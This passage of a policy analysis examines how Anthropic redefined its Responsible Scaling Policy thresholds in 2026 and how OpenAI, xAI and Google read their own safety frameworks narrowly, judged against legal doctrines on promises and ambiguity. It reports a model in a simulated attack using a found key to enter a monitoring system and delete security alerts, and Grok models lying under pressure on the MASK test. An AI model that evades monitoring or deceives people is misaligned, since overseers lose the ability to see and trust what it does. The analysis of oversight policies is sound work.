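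**Can statements by staff create an expectation?** Staff statements probably could not create an expectation by themselves, but they support the stricter reading of the written policy. A court would normally ask whether the speaker had real or apparent authority to make a promise for the organisation. The assurance in *Paponette* came from a minister, whereas Hubinger was a researcher arguing online who could not promise how Anthropic's board would vote. The private conversations are also hard to verify, and English courts want clear evidence of a disputed promise. But staff statements can show how well-informed people understood the policy, and Thomas's admission makes Habryka's recollections more credible. Williams and Freund add that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The statements would count for more if executives or recruiters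 had said the same things to people they were trying to persuade, but whether they did is unclear from the public record.

aysja wrote that many people had based career decisions on Anthropic's promise. Habryka said that some had planned their work assuming that Anthropic would protect its models from Chinese theft. He also estimated that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had gone into plans built on conditional commitments like Anthropic's. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that interest in evaluations began before those commitments and that evaluations had other uses. Habryka later accepted that he had overstated some of his figures.

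Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in the claims of reliance but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it. His criticism is fair, because nobody in these exchanges identified an employee who had taken a job, or an investor who had put in money, because of the commitment to pause. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people concerned about safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the critics, thought it plausible that the policy had also helped attract safety-minded investors but could not confirm this, and Thomas declined to discuss fundraising. A documented case would make the complaint much stronger, and closer to that of the few patients in *Coughlan*.

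**Is competition an overriding public interest?** Anthropic argues that the world would be less safe if a careful company fell behind, which is an appeal to the public interest rather than to its own revenue. Under *Paponette* it would have to prove this, and much of the evidence is missing. Karnofsky wrote that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, but he chose not to name them. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was arguably in the lead by then, in which case a short pause might have set it back less than Kaplan suggested. The people making the judgement also had a lot to lose from a pause. One commenter pointed out that Karnofsky stood to gain from Anthropic's success through his marriage.

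Competition is also a problematic reason to drop a promise that was partly meant to withstand it. Anthropic foresaw the problem in 2023, when it excluded other companies' models from its measure of risk to avoid a "race to the bottom". The political situation more plausibly changed. Karnofsky recalled that companies introduced these policies when the prospects for strict regulation seemed close to their peak, and a promise to go first makes more sense if others are likely to follow.

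A person who asked a court to hold Anthropic to the pause would therefore probably lose, because Anthropic had made a revisable promise to the world at large on a matter of high policy. Someone who asked only for notice and a chance to comment would have a much better case. The first outcome could change if it emerged that Anthropic had given specific assurances to recruits or investors, or that its rivals were too far behind to take advantage of a pause.

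### Why it matters that the change came early

Anthropic said that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It had not declared that any model had crossed the thresholds that required more than ASL-3, so by its own account the duty to pause had not begun, and the amendment was not strictly retroactive. The timing also gave employees, customers and legislators a chance to react before Anthropic had to decide what to do with a model above those thresholds. In May 2025 they had had eight days to react. Although critical, Mowshowitz thought that breaking the commitments openly now showed more integrity than breaking them silently later, and much more than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

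However, Anthropic decides for itself when a model has crossed a threshold, and Karnofsky's account shows why it might have been reluctant to say so. The company acknowledged that some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds and that it was unsure whether they had passed them. Its leaders also thought models might cross the higher thresholds within two years. That makes the amendment most like the one Larch made on 1 July. If the pressure Karnofsky described had already influenced Anthropic's assessments, the amendment came later in relation to the thresholds than it appeared to.

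## Anthropic redefines capability thresholds as its models approach them, 2026

Two weeks before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it had to decide whether its newest model could do a junior AI researcher's job. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this capability threshold AI R&D-4. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

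On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic did much of the work that an affirmative case would require, but maintained that it had no duty to write one.

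Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, did not include the AI R&D-4 threshold. By 8 July Anthropic had reworded its remaining threshold for AI research twice and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once.

| Date and version | Old wording | New wording | Anthropic's stated reason | Known about its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, 3.0 | AI R&D-4: can fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work | None | Part of a "comprehensive rewrite" | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had called this threshold increasingly hard to rule out |
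| 24 February, 3.0 | AI R&D-5: effective compute grows as much in one year as in two average years from 2018 to 2024 | A model could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year | Part of the same rewrite | Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 to be below even the lower threshold |
| 2 April, 3.1 | The February wording | AI advances at double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, or models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost | Readers had found the definition unclear | The February risk report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
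| 26 May, 3.3 | Can significantly help threat actors make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes | Can stand in for scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team could make a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19 | To "better track the threat model of concern" | Earlier system cards had argued that Anthropic's models were below the old threshold |
| 8 July, 3.4 | The April wording | The rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much | Steady progress should not count, even if only AI keeps it steady | METR later found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold |

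### The threshold that disappeared

After 24 February, Anthropic no longer had to say whether each new model could replace a junior researcher. Its only remaining threshold for AI research concerned the work of large, top-tier teams.

The new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, partly preserve the duty to write an affirmative case. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more than 60 pages long and argues for eight numbered claims. That is probably more than Anthropic would have written under version 2.2. But version 2.2 required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, while version 3 requires it to estimate the risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic could now comply by admitting to a serious risk and arguing that the benefits outweigh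 it.

The February determination can't have prompted the rewrite, because Anthropic had been working towards version 3.0 for about a year. The old rule also governed Opus 4.6. But Anthropic removed a threshold for later models just after acknowledging that it might soon be unable to show they were below it. Under version 2.2, failing to show this would have had the same effect as crossing the threshold.

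### Twice the progress and twice the productivity

The remaining threshold derives from AI R&D-5 in version 2.2, which Anthropic defined in terms of effective compute. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method that get more out of the same computing power. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 it grew by a factor of about 35 a year, the product of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements made after the main training run. A model family would reach AI R&D-5 if effective compute grew, or Anthropic projected that it would grow, by two years' worth at that rate in a single year. That is a factor of 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

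Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this calculation with a single sentence about compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers pointed out that the sentence could mean either that AI as a whole was advancing twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive.

These are very different thresholds. In a footnote to version 3.1, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and better algorithms add another factor of three, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years, an 81-fold increase, into one. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which would normally take three years.

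Researchers would have to work more than three times as fast to achieve this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a laboratory whose staff work twice as fast doesn't make discoveries twice as fast. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when they work faster. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling overall progress now requires researchers to be about ten times as productive, though she considers this very uncertain.

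Under the same simple model, the other reading, based on researchers' productivity, would have set a low threshold. If researchers were twice as productive, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and effective compute would grow by a factor of about 14 in a year instead of 9. Overall progress would be only about 20% faster than normal. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally estimated by the autumn that internal models sped them up about twelvefold. On the productivity reading, the company would have passed the threshold long before then.

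### A clarification in April, a revision in July

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled the question in favour of overall progress. It also gave two ways to reach the threshold. The first was for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second was for Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" it would expect without significant help from AI, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause, so that faster spending on chips alone would not count.

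Anthropic wrote on its policy page that this did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the changelog, it called the changes in this version "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

"Clarification" fits the choice between the two readings. American courts accept a clarification more readily if the old text was ambiguous and the clarification matches the rule-maker's earlier reading. The February sentence was ambiguous, and version 2.2 had measured overall progress, so Anthropic was returning to its earlier definition.

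The new baseline was a substantive change. The old one was the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, which outsiders could estimate from published research, as Anthropic had done. Anthropic replaced it with the pace it would have expected without AI's help, which nobody can observe and which Anthropic has most of the data to estimate. The change could make the threshold easier or harder to reach, depending on how fast progress would otherwise have been.

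In July, Anthropic addressed the problem that, under the new baseline, the first condition in the April text could be met without progress speeding up. Suppose that effective compute still grows ninefold a year, as it always has, but would have grown only threefold without AI because researchers were running out of ideas. Three times three is nine, so AI has doubled the rate of progress and the condition is met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic had seen, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed significantly. In the example, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold a year to meet this requirement.

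Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may simply continue. This is a good reason if the danger is runaway acceleration, but a weaker one if the danger is that people lose track of research that AI mostly does, because AI is responsible for half of all progress in the example and the situation still counts as normal under the July text.

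Anthropic also changed the end of the definition, from a trend that "could lead to" even greater acceleration in the April text to one that seemed likely to in the July text. Both July changes made the threshold harder to reach, and anything that meets the July definition also meets the April one. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it "revises" the threshold, and did not call this a clarification.

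### What Anthropic's figures showed for 15 July

Another amendment in version 3.4 allowed a Risk Report to describe Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, described its models as of 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reported that these models included one more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, noted that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the results to be informative.

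In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

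METR, which read the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. From the private report's figures, it calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

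The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to be conclusive. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how imprecise such estimates are. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

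Cotra concluded from the same study that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Her view is compatible with that of the researchers who leaned against a crossing in July, because the study covers the period up to October.

Outsiders can't tell whether the July amendment changed the answer for 15 July, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic very probably had most of the relevant figures when it changed the definition on 8 July, so this was close to changing the threshold after seeing the results. The amendment's effect depends on how fast progress would have been without AI. If progress would have slowed, Anthropic's pace could have been double the expected rate without being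 double its past record, and the amendment would have kept the company below the threshold. If progress would have sped up anyway, the amendment would have made no difference, because the April text already required double the expected rate, which would have been harder to reach than double the past record. In the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration in 2025, which suggests that progress would have sped up anyway, but it also believed that AI had become a key factor in keeping up the faster pace.

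Employees might have noticed the difference in tone between the public and private reports. But in version 3.4 Anthropic also cut the number of staff it promised to show the full report, from all employees with regular security clearance to at least 200. The rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic reasonably explained that a growing company needs to restrict its most sensitive information. Yet the policy still relies on employees to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much.

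### The threshold that Anthropic said it had met

While METR was finishing its review, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of a paragraph in Anthropic's prospectus.

| Date filed | What Anthropic told investors about acceleration and the threshold |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
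| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

In the last version, Anthropic also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are compatible, because either a single model's capabilities or the company's expected pace of progress can meet the threshold.

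As of 12 November, the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August risk report, so version 3.4 was in force when Anthropic made the determination. The company had not announced the determination on that page or in its newsroom. The news appeared first in the prospectus, possibly because a company can be liable for misleading investors in one.

Anthropic declared the threshold met under its strictest definition so far, and before it had observed the required acceleration in its current models. This is evidence against the most cynical account of the amendments, that Anthropic wanted above all to avoid declaring a threshold met. If it had, it could have kept reporting an acceleration of slightly less than twofold, or waited for a model that clearly met the definition. The April amendment helped make the early declaration possible by also letting Anthropic act on what it expected.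 The February text had required it to determine that "a model" could compress two years of progress into one. The change was a real improvement, because Anthropic had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened.

A determination based on forecasts is also harder to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen.

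It is also unclear what the determination requires Anthropic to do. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through its expected progress, it may have no such model yet. The commitment to delay when Anthropic is clearly in the lead also covers a model it will "imminently develop", but Anthropic may not think its lead is clear enough. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications. In the meantime it had submitted the August report to METR, and since version 3.2 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report.

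### New biological and chemical weapons

The threshold for novel weapons has also had three definitions since 2025. In version 2.2, Anthropic asked whether a model could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state programme. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it asked whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons that could do damage "far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19.

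Since version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, to meet the threshold a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model to complete the whole process, when it would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and says there might be hundreds of these specialists. It compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023.

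In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described this as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model had not crossed the new one. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes the passage in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* and points out that Anthropic made this judgement unilaterally and applied the old arguments without repeating the analyses.

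A model could meet the old wording without meeting the new wording in the May text. Suppose a model greatly speeds up part of an expert team's work on an exceptionally destructive weapon, but the team still needs a leading specialist for the rest. The model meets the old wording because it gives significant help, but it does not meet the new wording because it does not replace the specialist.

A model could also meet the new wording but not the old, because Anthropic lowered the amount of damage required. The old text concerned weapons with consequences far beyond those of COVID-19, and the new text also covers weapons with comparable consequences. A model that could fully replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would therefore meet only the new threshold. The amendment made the threshold harder to meet by requiring full replacement of the specialist, and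 easier to meet by including less destructive weapons. Which effect is larger depends on whether models can give substantial help with the worst weapons before they can replace a specialist for somewhat less destructive ones.

Anthropic's statement about its past arguments does not answer this objection, because it covers only models that were below the old threshold, not a future model that would have been above it. Even for past models, the statement is true only if the arguments were about missing expertise. An argument that a model could not help with anything far worse than COVID-19 would not show that the model was below the new threshold.

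On its policy page and in the changelog, Anthropic instead wrote that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold, and in the August report it listed both this change and the one to the AI research threshold under the heading "Updated threshold". Those descriptions are more accurate than "clarification". A reader who saw only the Opus 4.8 system card would have had less reason to compare the two texts.

The change probably had less practical effect than it would have had a year earlier. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has planned mainly to extend its ASL-3 protections at this capability level, whereas it previously expected to need ASL-4. It therefore had less to lose by crossing the threshold in May, and less reason to redefine the threshold for its own convenience.

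### Were the old thresholds worth keeping?

Anthropic's best defence is that its early thresholds measured the danger badly. It wrote them before anyone had seen models with these abilities, and experience showed where they went wrong. Under version 2.2, a doubling of effective compute growth would have met a threshold even if the only cause was a surge in spending on chips. The phrase "significantly help" could cover anything from a useful summary of the literature to the solution of the hardest problem in a weapons programme, while the new text identifies what holds such programmes back. Keeping a bad threshold could also do harm, by leading a company to assign its limited safety staff to a model that poses little danger and neglect a dangerous one.

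The defence is strong for the content of most of these amendments. Requiring that automated research be a plausible cause of the acceleration is an obvious improvement, and so is lowering the bar for a weapon's destructiveness. The defence is less convincing for the deletion of AI R&D-4. Anthropic had found that threshold hard to assess, but this does not show that the threshold was unimportant. A company that can no longer tell whether its model could replace a junior researcher has learned something important about the model. If the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported is even roughly right, Anthropic probably could not have ruled out AI R&D-4 by the autumn and would have had to write the affirmative case.

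The defence also doesn't explain why a new threshold had to replace the old one immediately. Anthropic could have kept reporting against the old wording for one more Risk Report, so readers could see whether any model met one definition and not the other. This would have taken little extra work for the July amendment, since both texts required Anthropic to estimate the rate of progress without AI. Matching results would have supported its claim that the changes were not a way of avoiding the threshold.

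In versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it "may be sensible" to add AI research thresholds that models would reach sooner or that are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards attached. AI R&D-4 had been an earlier threshold of this kind, and by July Anthropic had not added another.

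## Reading a rule narrowly instead of amending it: OpenAI, xAI and Google

Whenever Anthropic loosened a threshold or dropped a commitment, it published a new version of its policy, which critics could compare with the old one. A company can get the same result without changing the text, by deciding that the rule does not cover the model it wants to release. Between August 2025 and February 2026, critics accused xAI, OpenAI and Google of releasing models without meeting conditions in their own policies, and none of the companies had amended the disputed passage.

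### OpenAI adds a condition to a safeguard

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

The framework's table lists the risk and the safeguards for each threshold in separate columns. OpenAI's safeguards column for High cybersecurity requires protection against misuse for external release. It also requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", or wide use inside the company. The risk column describes a model that could get around OpenAI's own monitoring and other controls. OpenAI wrote that this would be dangerous "in conjunction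 with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI then interpreted the safeguards column as if it included that phrase. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. Readers might think that every model with High cybersecurity capability needed misalignment safeguards for internal use, but OpenAI said the "intended meaning" was to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, so on its reading the requirement did not apply. It promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions.

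The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks or face fines. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI seemed to be claiming ambiguity instead of admitting it hadn't followed its plan. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that the wording was clear, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher), which presents the Midas Project's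 findings.

The critics have the more natural reading. Other entries in the safeguards column state their own conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added one about autonomy. The framework's second table, for capabilities that OpenAI was still studying, already requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category. If the cybersecurity entry also covered only autonomous models, it would largely repeat that requirement. In April 2025, long before any results, an outside commentator read the entry as the critics do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, though with the word "probably".

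OpenAI's reading has some basis. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI chooses safeguards by asking how the associated risk could arise. The only misalignment risk described for High cybersecurity depends on autonomy, so a safeguard against it might seem pointless for a model without autonomy.

But the framework already covered that situation. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one way to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the requirement applied, then tried to meet it with a report showing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group would have had to decide whether that evidence was sufficient. OpenAI told Nolan that the group's expert judgement supported its view of the model's autonomy, but under OpenAI's reading of the requirement, it did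 not have to make the full case.

### How strong was the evidence about autonomy?

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. Some outside evidence supported its conclusion. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model did not complete any of the multi-stage attack scenarios. The model often made partial progress but could not keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next.

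Other evidence pointed the opposite way. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. In one simulated attack, it set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used the key to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. This shows some of the skill in evading controls that the risk column describes, but not that the model would turn against OpenAI, because the testers had told it to attack the network.

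OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to two capabilities. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Without robust tests for long-range autonomy, it could hardly rule that out either, yet it took the lack of positive evidence as enough to treat the model as lacking it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both capabilities, the misalignment safeguards would have been necessary even under its own reading of the rule.

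On the critics' reading, OpenAI was probably in breach unless it could prove that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and it admitted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. It also did not argue in the card that its internal use was too small to count as "large-scale".

The same question soon arose for a general-purpose model, because OpenAI also applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to the model described in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the framework. More urgently, OpenAI by then had preliminary evidence, disclosed in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that an upcoming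 model, Astra, might meet the higher, "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

### xAI exceeds its own limit on lying

xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a rule that was much harder to call ambiguous. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that its criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester separately asks the model the same thing without the role. If the model answers no there but yes to the tourist, it has lied. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

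| Date | What xAI published | MASK dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Risk Management Framework | Limit: below 50% |
| 26 August 2025 | Model card for Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| 19 September 2025 | Model card for Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| 17 November 2025 | Model card for Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| 30 December 2025 | Framework revised to comply with California law | Limit: below 50% |
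| 7 April 2026 | Model card for Grok 4.20 | Tested on a "modified version" of MASK |
| 30 June 2026 | New framework | No numerical limit |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, confirms the figure of 71.9%. xAI did not mention the limit in the card, so it never expressly claimed that coding models were exempt. It wrote that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Earlier in the same card, however, xAI explained that it was running most of its usual evaluations because people could use the model for general chat.

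*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticized xAI for not making the limit depend on a model's capabilities or use. Gallagher added that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, such as coding models, than with models that only chat.

xAI had a better defence than the one it gave. At the end of the framework it wrote that for a particular "type of release" the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. This could have served as an escape clause for a coding model. But xAI's example was a release to certain trusted parties, whereas it offered Grok Code Fast 1 to businesses and, through partner companies, to end users. It also didn't invoke the clause or explain why the benefits outweighed the risk.

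The explanation about coding does not work for the next model, Grok 4 Fast, which was a general-purpose model that customers could run with or without step-by-step reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that it lied on 47% of the questions with reasoning and 63% without. xAI could say that the model passed, because one of its modes did. Larch had the same kind of freedom, because it could choose between a best score of 56% and an average of 48%.

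According to the card, telling the model to be truthful in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) cut the rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. xAI had said in the framework that it gave its models such an instruction. But it wrote in the card that the prompt it had deployed contained no explicit instruction against deception, and it advised developers who particularly needed truthful answers to add one.

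Grok 4.1 scored just under the 50% limit in both modes, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Its 49% with reasoning is hard to distinguish from 50%, because chance typically moves a score of this size by about 1.6 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions.

xAI (2025) repeated the limit without an exception for coding models when it revised the framework in December. That was an obvious opportunity to write the exception down, if xAI believed there was one. In April it changed the test instead. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports using a modified MASK dataset, although the published limit still referred to MASK. By the end of June the limit was gone, and xAI (2026) described its release decisions as "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

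The AI Lab Watch post had argued from the start that the limit was nearly meaningless. MASK mostly tests whether a model will lie when told to support a particular conclusion, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals, and 50% would be far too high even for a good test. If that is right, exceeding the limit did little direct harm to safety, and xAI had a good reason to replace it. But xAI did not give that reason when it released the coding model. Because xAI disregarded a lenient rule within a week, outsiders also have little reason to expect it to follow a stricter one.

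### Google relies on earlier evaluations

Google's case was about whether it had to test again after an update. On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

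Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. After a further question, Google said it had done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the release was safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that for seven days the public had been using a frontier model whose evaluations Google had not published.

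The inference is plausible but unproven. The comparison of scores somewhat overstates the effect of the update, because Deep Think already existed as a mode of Gemini 3 and some of the gain over plain Gemini 3 Pro may date from before February. Skill at abstract puzzles is also not dangerous in itself.

Google's first answer is still weak, because the passage refers to an increase in performance, not a change in the underlying model. A score that more than doubles is a good reason to check whether more dangerous abilities have improved too. The second answer is better, because Google promised in the quoted words to run evaluations, not to publish them, and may have complied if it ran suitable ones before the release. It would have been simpler for Google to say so at first, and without the results nobody outside the company can judge whether the additional tests covered the dangers in its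 framework.

### Interpretation after the results are in

Larch could have added a condition in the same way on 6 March by deciding that its 50% threshold had always been meant only for models that can also order laboratory supplies. Its model can't do this, so the 56% score would no longer matter, and a redline of the policy would show no changes.

When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. OpenAI put its reading of the framework in the report on the model itself, so readers had even less notice of it than of Anthropic's narrower security standard in May 2025. Because OpenAI said the framework had always meant this, it had no breach to record.

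A vaguer rule gives a company more of these choices. xAI's 2025 frameworks also required its systems to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but xAI did not say whether this included questions with a trick added to get around the safeguards. In tests for Grok 4.1, its filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, and 20% when the tester added such a trick. The model might have refused some of the questions the filter missed, so the share it answered could be lower. But a company with results like these could report a pass or a failure under the same policy, depending on which questions it counted.

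The two checks that American courts apply to supposed clarifications only partly support OpenAI. Its old text was arguably ambiguous, but OpenAI cited no earlier statement of the intended meaning in its note. A draft or internal memo from April 2025 would have helped considerably. xAI can't claim ambiguity, at least for Grok Code Fast 1, because 71.9% is above 50% on any reading. Google's word "material" is vague when applied to small gains, but hardly so for a gain of this size.

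### Reading ambiguity against the drafter

In contract law, if a term has two reasonable meanings, a court may choose the one that is worse for the party who wrote it. The reasoning behind this rule, called *contra proferentem*, is that the drafter could have been clearer and should not gain from being vague. Courts often apply it to insurance policies, which the insurer drafts and the customer can only accept or refuse.

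Under this rule, OpenAI's claim that its wording was ambiguous would count against it, whereas in an ordinary argument ambiguity helps the company by making the breach uncertain. In a court that applied *contra proferentem*, OpenAI would have conceded that its wording had two reasonable readings, and the court could then adopt the one that required the safeguards. OpenAI could still have tried to satisfy the requirement by showing that the model lacked autonomy, but it would have had to produce the evidence. For Grok 4 Fast, the 63% score would count, since xAI had not said that one passing mode was enough.

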